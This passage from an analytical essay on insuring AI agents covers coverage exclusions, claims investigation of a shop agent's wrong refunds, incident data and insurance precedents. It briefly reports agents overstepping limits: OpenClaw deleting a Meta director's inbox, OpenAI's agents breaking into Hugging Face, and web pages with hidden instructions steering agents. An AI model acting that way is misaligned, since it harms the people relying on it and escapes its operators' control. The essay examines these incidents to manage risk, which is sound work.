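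Almost every mistake by an agent begins with the model's output, so an insurer could use an exclusion for "failures of the model" to refuse nearly any claim. A fairer exclusion would apply only when the same fault in a provider's service affects many companies. The insurer would then need good logs to show that a series of wrong refunds came from the provider's update and not from the shop's own instructions.

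### Paying part of the loss

A sublimit is a compromise between full cover and exclusion. If each policy in the example paid at most $20,000 for a provider's failure, and each customer lost $200,000, the insurer's worst case would fall from $2 billion to $200 million. The standard deviation of the average claim would fall to about $1,900. Each customer would bear the remaining $180,000 but would have some money for emergency repairs. This seems better than a complete exclusion, if the insurer states the sublimit clearly.

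Munich Re already limits the payment under each of its performance guarantees. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* observes that the guarantees' regular reporting could also reveal a cluster of failures early.

An insurer can instead buy reinsurance, but a reinsurer that covered twenty insurers like the one in the example would face $40 billion in claims from the same failure. The reinsurer can balance this risk by also covering hurricanes and earthquakes, which are unrelated to AI models, but its capital still limits how much of the risk it can take.

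Catastrophe bonds let insurers raise money from other investors, who put the full amount into a trust and earn high interest. If a specified disaster happens, the insurer uses the money to pay claims. Because the money is already in the trust, the insurer doesn't have to worry that investors won't pay, but setting aside the full amount makes this cover expensive. According to Trout and colleagues, these bonds provide only about 0.5% of cover in the cyber market.

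For AI, nobody has agreed on what event should trigger the payment. A bond that paid after a 12-hour outage would have paid nothing for a fault like GPT-4o's, because the model stayed online. If the trigger were instead a provider withdrawing an update, the bond might pay when nobody had lost anything. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* points out that investors also have little past data for judging the risk.

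### An industry mutual

After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, American reactor operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and share data on incidents. They are also insured by a mutual they own, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which rewards good practice with lower premiums. Serious incidents fell sharply after the accident, and Trout and colleagues attribute much of the drop to this arrangement. They propose a similar one for the companies that build the most advanced AI models.

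Such companies understand the technology far better than an ordinary insurer, and each would have a financial reason to object to a competitor's carelessness. But there are very few of them to share a loss. Nuclear operators share about $13 billion of liability for a major accident. If five AI companies shared the same amount, each would owe $2.6 billion, possibly just as customers were losing trust in all of them.

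A mutual of this kind would also do little for the shop, because it would pay only for losses the providers are liable for, and the providers' contracts exclude liability for most of the shop's losses. Companies that use agents could form their own mutual, which *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* considers plausible in industries where members face similar risks. That mutual would still have to limit its cover for provider failures, since similar companies may well use the same models.

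### Where private insurance runs out

Trout and colleagues think losses in the "low tens of billions" of dollars would strain private insurers but not exceed their capacity. Elsewhere in the paper, they expect virtually no private cover for losses above $50 billion. They don't derive either figure from a model of AI losses, so both are judgements. A provider failure that cost 10,000 companies $2 million each would total $20 billion, which is within the range they think private insurers could cover. But those insurers would pay nothing if all the companies' policies excluded provider failures.

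For losses above the boundary, Trout and colleagues want governments to share the cost. They point to American nuclear insurance, in which ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of an accident, the industry covers the next $13 billion, and the government covers the rest. They say this scheme has made the government a modest profit. The federal terrorism insurance programme, created after the attacks of 11 September 2001, is closer to a subsidy, and they cite evidence that it has encouraged insurers or their customers to take less care.

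The argument for acting early is that governments usually step in after a disaster anyway. After the 2001 attacks, insurers stopped covering terrorism, and major construction projects halted because their loans required that cover. A government that agrees terms in advance can charge for its promise and demand safety measures in return. But it may underprice the risk, and taxpayers would then subsidise some of the world's richest companies. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* predicts that a backstop will come last among the remedies it compares, because no AI disaster has yet forced politicians to create one.

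A backstop that reimburses insurers would also do nothing for customers whose policies exclude provider failures. To help them, the government would have to require insurers to offer that cover in exchange for its support.

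## Claims, investigations and whether insurance reduces harm

An insurer that excludes a model provider's failures has to show, after a loss, that the provider's model was at fault. The policyholder has to show what happened and how much it cost. Both rely on records that the policyholder started keeping before anything went wrong.

### From first notice to payment

Suppose the shop waives its 30-day refund limit for goods that arrived damaged, and its agent judges customers' descriptions of the damage. One weekend the agent approves 1,000 late refunds averaging $80, several times the usual number. The shop's insurance policy covers wrong refunds above a $10,000 deductible but excludes losses from faults in the provider's model. A manager calls the insurer on Monday.

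The first job is to stop the agent. Cyber insurers run a 24-hour hotline and send in lawyers, investigators and publicists at rates agreed in advance. Trout and colleagues recommend the same service for agents, plus technicians who can isolate a running agent or roll it back to a safe version. At the shop, someone has to disable the refund tool and cancel the agent's access keys, in case another copy is still running.

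Before anyone repairs the agent, the shop should copy everything the investigation will need:

| Step | Records needed | What happens without them |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the agent | List of its tools, keys and running copies | One copy may go on sending refunds |
| Preserve evidence | Traces, instructions, rules, and any outside text the agent read | The repair may overwrite the evidence |
| Reconstruct events | Every tool call with its inputs, result and time | The insurer has only the shop's account and the payment records |
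| Rerun the task | Model version, settings, instructions and retrieved documents | Nobody can separate the model's faults from the shop's |
| Assign the cause | Dated record of changes, approvals and earlier tests | The shop and its suppliers blame one another |
| Value the loss | Payments, the usual refund rate and money recovered | The insurer can't tell wrong refunds from right ones |

Text from outside sources is easy to overlook, and a web page with hidden instructions may have changed or disappeared by the time an investigator looks for it. Li describes two incidents with OpenClaw, a personal AI agent, in which it was hard to work out what the agent had done and why. In one, it deleted the inbox of a director at Meta's AI lab. In the other, it escalated a user's dispute with an insurance company, and the insurer reopened its investigation.

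### Finding the cause

What happened at the shop that weekend has at least four possible causes. The provider may have changed the model, the shop may have changed the instructions, the agent may have read a faulty policy document, or customers may have shared a description of damage that the agent always accepted. The traces can show fairly quickly whether either of the last two happened, because they contain the document and the customers' messages.

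To separate the model from the instructions, the investigators need to rerun the task. Suppose staff read 200 of the weekend's refunds at random and judge 150 of them wrong. The investigators replay those 150 conversations up to the point of decision, with each combination of old and new parts:

| Model | Instructions | Wrong refunds approved again |
|---|---|---|
| New | New | 96% |
| Old | New | 93% |
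| New | Old | 8% |
| Old | Old | 7% |

The new instructions caused the loss, perhaps because somebody added a line on Friday about giving customers the benefit of the doubt. The exclusion for model faults therefore doesn't apply. But if the agent had approved the wrong refunds only when both the model and the instructions were new, neither change alone would have caused the loss. No further experiment could then single out one change as the cause, so the policy needs a rule for joint causes.

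Trout and colleagues also suggest testing the provider's model on the same prompts without any of the shop's software. If the bare model makes the same mistake, the model is more likely to be the cause. This test works better for an invented fact than for a refund decision, which the bare model may get wrong only because it has no access to the shop's orders or policies.

Rerunning a model can fail to reproduce an error. The provider may have withdrawn the old model, and outputs vary between runs, so an error that appears in 2% of runs has about an even chance of not appearing in 35 attempts. Researchers can sometimes examine a model's internal workings, but Trout and colleagues don't expect this to be practical for claims soon, because the tools are immature and providers restrict access to their models.

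Good investigators also ask why the shop let the change through. Trout and colleagues take aviation as their model, where investigators examine the maintenance schedule and training behind a broken part as well as the part itself. At the shop, an investigator could correctly conclude that the agent misjudged the damage, but learning that anyone in marketing can edit the agent's instructions without a test could prevent the next loss.

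### Working out the payment

In the sample of 200 refunds, 75% were wrong, so the shop lost about $60,000 of the $80,000 it paid out. It owed the rest anyway. Given the sample size, the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from $55,000 to $65,000. After the deductible, the insurer would pay about $50,000.

Many losses are harder to value. Claims Journal reports that business interruption is commonly the largest part of a cyber claim, and the amount depends on what the company would have earned without the incident. A shop whose agent is off for a week would have to show how many sales it lost, excluding purchases that customers came back to make later.

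The investigators' finding can also help the shop under one policy and hurt it under another. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* points out that the same loss can count as a cyber incident, a technology error or a professional failure, among other things. If the trace proves that the agent caused a loss, a policy that names AI may pay, but a general liability insurer could use the same trace to refuse. The law firm Shumaker explains in *The New AI Coverage Fight* that the insurer may argue that even harm from a chatbot's statement "arises out of" AI. A company with both policies should report the loss under both before committing to one description.

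Few claims justify a full investigation. One that costs $20,000 is reasonable for a disputed $500,000 claim but far too expensive for Jake Moffatt's C$812.02. For small claims, insurers will need simple rules, such as paying whenever the trace shows a refund that the company's written policy forbids.

### An almost empty public record

There appears to be no public account of an insurer paying a claim on a policy written for AI agents, or of a court deciding whether one should. Some claims may have been paid without becoming public, since insurers and customers usually settle privately. Rosanes cites a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher in which one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already had losses linked to AI. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a broker with 200 clients would answer yes even if only one had such a loss, and the loss might not involve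 an agent or lead to a claim. In December 2026, Lyons described disputes over AI exclusions as still to come.

The closest court decision concerns social media. In February 2026 a Delaware court ruled in *Hartford Casualty v. Instagram* that Meta's insurers did not have to defend the company against several thousand lawsuits over harm to children. According to *Delaware Judge* (Mealey's, 2026), the judge found nothing in the allegations to suggest that Meta's conduct was accidental. Malone and O'Neill (2026), lawyers who represent policyholders, call the ruling "potentially troubling" in *Meta Coverage Ruling Could Erode Broad Duty To Defend*.

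The law firm Barnes & Thornburg explains in *Insurance Coverage for Emerging AI and Social Media Liabilities* that the court did not treat the harm as an accident because Meta had intended its design choices. The firm adds that the ruling didn't address whether the insurers must pay any judgments against Meta. Coverage for those judgments still seems unlikely, because an insurer's duty to pay is generally narrower than its duty to defend.

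An insurer could use the same reasoning against a company that deliberately let its agent act alone. The company would have a better answer than Meta, whose accusers say it intended the engagement that caused the harm. A shop that gives its agent a refund tool, for example, doesn't intend it to issue wrong refunds. The argument also matters mostly for policies that cover only accidents, whereas professional liability policies are meant to cover careless work.

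### What insurers learn and keep to themselves

A paid claim should lead to changes that prevent or limit similar losses. The shop could cap refunds for damage at $5,000 a day, which would have held the weekend's payments to $10,000. A standards body could require a test of every change to an agent's instructions. The insurer could ask its other customers who is allowed to make such changes, and charge more to those that don't test them.

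As with pricing, claims data may arrive too late to be much use. Insurers react faster to news. Claims Journal's *As AI Laws Proliferate, Liability and Coverage Questions Multiply* (2026) quotes Michelle Worrall of the cyber insurance agency Resilience as saying that many insurers "really tapped their brakes" after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. She expects insurers to keep changing their policy wording on AI.

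Lawyers can stop the lessons of an incident from reaching other companies. A written finding that the shop let marketing staff edit the agent without testing the changes would help other shops, but a customer suing the shop could use it as proof of carelessness. Trout and colleagues cite evidence from cybersecurity that companies and their insurers have suppressed investigators' findings for this reason. They want insurers to require a structured report before settling a major claim, and governments to change the rules that make honest reports legally risky.

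Insurers also have a commercial reason to keep their data private. An insurer that has seen 25 agent claims can estimate how often they occur only to within about 40% either way. Ten such insurers could narrow that to about 12% by pooling their claims. All ten could then set prices more accurately, but the one with the most claims would give its rivals more than it got back. In the US, the McCarran-Ferguson Act lets insurers pool claims data, but major cyber insurers waited until 2021 to form CyberAcuView, which analyses its members' combined data.

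Trout and colleagues argue that AI insurers should share their data sooner because it loses its value within months. The argument is reasonable, but data that goes out of date quickly is also worth less to a pool. AIUC, a young company with few claims of its own, would gain more from sharing than a large insurer would.

### Incident databases

Volunteers compile the public AI Incident Database, mainly from news reports. Researchers at MIT classify its entries, and George Washington University keeps a database of AI lawsuits. These sources are useful for learning what can go wrong but poor for pricing insurance, because Trout and colleagues know of no public database that regularly records what an incident cost, and a shop that loses $60,000 over a weekend has no reason to tell a journalist.

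Aviation is much better at collecting reports of safety problems. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a voluntary scheme designed to protect the privacy of people who make these reports. Trout and colleagues would like the US standards agency NIST to run something similar for AI. Each entry would record the type of system, the model version, the kind of harm, the estimated loss, the causes and any logs. Reports of near misses are especially valuable because near misses are much more common than accidents. Companies are least likely to volunteer these reports, so Trout and colleagues expect governments will have to make some disclosure compulsory.

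Few such requirements apply to AI agents. Much of what companies report under the EU's AI Act will go only to the authorities. A US plan for a centre to share information on AI threats appears to have stalled, and it would have covered only critical infrastructure.

### Are incidents becoming rarer?

AIUC used public sources of this kind to estimate that incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% from 2023 to 2025. Incidents roughly doubled each year, reaching 3.77 times their 2023 level by 2025. Usage grew by about 350% a year, reaching 19.26 times its 2023 level.

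AIUC set each data series to 1 in 2023 and averaged them. The incident index has four parts:

- generative AI incidents in the AI Incident Database
- OpenAI's counts of user complaints, content it removed and reports of child abuse material
- Anthropic's counts of banned accounts and reports of child abuse material
- lawsuits over generative AI, of which AIUC found 173 filed in the three years

The usage index combines the number of ChatGPT and Gemini users, daily messages to ChatGPT, the volume of text that models process, and business spending on access to models. AIUC counted business spending twice because the other measures mostly reflect consumers.

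To test the result, AIUC recalculated it without each series in turn, and the ratio fell by 69% to 89%. AIUC then left out two series at a time, and the ratio still fell in all but one of the 36 combinations. In the exception, which kept only the two companies' own counts, the incident index rose to 145.8.

AIUC reasonably attributes that figure to missing data, but the figure also reveals a problem with the main index. Public incidents roughly doubled and lawsuits roughly tripled. If the other two series averaged 145.8, the average of all four would be about 74, not 3.77. Anthropic's series can't start at 1, because it has no figure for bans in 2023 and reported no abuse material that year. AIUC must have handled the gaps in a way it doesn't describe.

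The direction of the result doesn't depend on this, because lawsuits alone grew threefold while usage grew about 19-fold, so lawsuits per unit of use fell 84%. A more serious problem is that the counts may not reflect real harm. Trout and colleagues warn that the news media may lose interest as AI failures become routine. If the share of incidents that reach the public fell from one in 10 to one in 50, that would produce an 80% fall even if safety hadn't improved. They also warn that the companies' counts rise when a company looks harder for abuse, that three yearly figures can't establish a trend, and that the index mixes real harm with harm the companies prevented.

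The only comparison within a single company is much less encouraging. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation counts grew 5.1-fold and ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the count per message fell by about 12%. An 80% fall over two years would be equivalent to about 56% a year. Better detection may have raised OpenAI's counts and hidden some of the improvement.

Very little of this concerns agents at work. Reports of child abuse material and lawsuits over the books used to train a model provide no evidence about wrong refunds. AIUC also has an interest in the finding, since a falling rate makes AI look insurable. A lower rate doesn't mean lower claims for an insurer, because even by AIUC's figures the number of incidents nearly quadrupled in two years, and the index doesn't measure how much each one cost.

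### Electrical standards, anaesthesia and crash tests

Trout and colleagues argue that insurers have made earlier technologies safer and could do the same for agents. Their oldest example is Underwriters Laboratories, a testing body that property insurers founded. In 1996 it published a standard for devices that cut the power when they detect dangerous sparking in a home's wiring, and the American electrical code required these devices from 1999. Government engineers estimated that they could prevent at least half of electrical fires. Home fires involving electrical failure fell 27%, from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019.

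The devices probably explain only part of the fall, because electrical codes apply mainly to new wiring. If a fifth of homes had the devices by 2019, and they prevented half of the electrical fires in those homes, electrical fires would have fallen by 10%. Safer appliances and the replacement of old wiring could account for much of the rest. Insurers had stopped funding Underwriters Laboratories long before 1996, so the fall is better evidence for technical standards than for insurance.

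Insurers had a more direct role in anaesthesia. In the Closed Claims Project, American anaesthetists study insurers' files on finished malpractice claims to find out what harms patients. Insurers then cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who followed the resulting advice. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Over the same period, death and permanent brain damage fell from 56% of claims to 32%.

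The share of claims is the weaker of these figures, because it would also fall if patients made more claims over minor injuries. Nobody can say how much of the tenfold fall in deaths the project caused, because it began only in the mid-1980s, just as hospitals were adopting monitors that warn when a patient's oxygen runs low, and drugs and training improved too. The project probably helped, since it showed doctors which failures were killing patients and gave them a financial reason to act.

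The third example is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests car models and publishes a rating for each. People in rollover crashes were 27% less likely to be killed or seriously injured in cars from 2010 to 2016 than in cars from 1995 to 1999. Trout and colleagues attribute much of this to changes that manufacturers made to earn better ratings. The newer cars also had more side and curtain airbags, and federal regulators tightened their rule on roof strength. Trout and colleagues say that ratings, competition and regulation reinforce one another, which is plausible but makes it impossible to determine how much of the improvement is due to insurers.

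In the anaesthesia and car examples, insurers gathered evidence of what caused injuries and shared it across the industry. Insurers of AI agents have not yet done either on a similar scale.

### The cyber record

Cyber insurance is the most relevant precedent for AI insurance, and also the least encouraging. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) argues that a strong cyber insurance market pushes companies to improve their defences and that AI insurance could do the same. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars, including Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, generally doubt that cyber insurers have reduced harm this way. *Operational Agency* (2026) also expresses hope that AI insurers will learn to reward particular safety practices, but cites research showing that cyber insurers struggled to identify which precautions work, even as their questionnaires grew more detailed. An insurer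 that doesn't know which precautions work may give discounts for ineffective ones.

Trout and colleagues reply by citing insurers' loss ratios, the share of premiums paid out in claims. Among the 20 largest American cyber insurance groups, the best-performing quarter of insurers had an average loss ratio of 29% in recent years, far below that of the whole market. The gap between the best and worst quarters of insurers widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware attacks surged. They conclude that careful insurers choose better customers and help them prevent losses.

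The figures are much weaker evidence than they look. The best quarter is defined as the insurers with the lowest loss ratios, so it will beat the market even if all insurers are equally good. Suppose 20 identical insurers each expect ten large claims a year, and each claim costs 5% of premiums. By luck alone, the best five would average a loss ratio of around 30% and the worst five around 70%. The gap could also have widened in 2020 without better discipline. If every insurer's loss ratio had risen by 40%, a gap of 53 points would have become 74. An insurer can also lower its loss ratio by charging more. It would be better evidence if the same insurers did well year after year, with prices and types of customer held equal.

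Trout and colleagues also cite a German survey in which cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years among insured businesses and by 250% across the economy. This evidence is more relevant than insurers' profits because it concerns losses. But insurers turn away companies with poor security, and careful companies may be more likely to buy insurance, so losses could have risen less among insured businesses even if insurers did nothing to help them.

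Insurers also have less incentive to prevent harm because they pay for only part of it. In the average breach at an insured company, insurance covers 28% of the loss. If an insurer paid 28% of the shop's losses, a guardrail that prevented $24,000 of them a year would save the insurer $6,720. The insurer wouldn't pay $10,000 a year for that guardrail, even though the shop should.

Cyber insurance that pays ransoms can make ransomware more profitable and so encourage more attacks. This objection applies less to insurance for AI agents. Ordinary mistakes, such as misreading a refund policy, aren't attempts to make money, so covering them shouldn't lead to more of them in this way, though it could still make the business using the agent less careful.

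Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that insurers sometimes model the causes of a risk, such as the physics of hurricanes, instead of waiting for claims. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers expected a serious incident about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. That estimate proved roughly right, unlike a government report's estimate of once in 20,000 years. But those insurers employed engineers who inspected a small number of similar plants, and inspecting thousands of shops with different agents would be far too expensive.

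The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, argues in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) that insurers already regulate American AI, and do it badly, by excluding AI risks instead of setting standards for them. It says that many businesses are effectively prohibited from doing what they can't insure. This seems exaggerated for agents. Kenneally told Hinton that most companies have lost cover without realising it. These companies go on using AI, and an exclusion they haven't noticed can't make them more careful.

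Competition also weakens insurers' power to set conditions. Claims Journal reports that global cyber insurance prices fell by 4% in the third quarter of 2026, the thirteenth quarterly fall in a row. When insurers are cutting prices to win customers, an insurer that insists on testing an agent every three months may lose business to a rival that asks only for a completed questionnaire.
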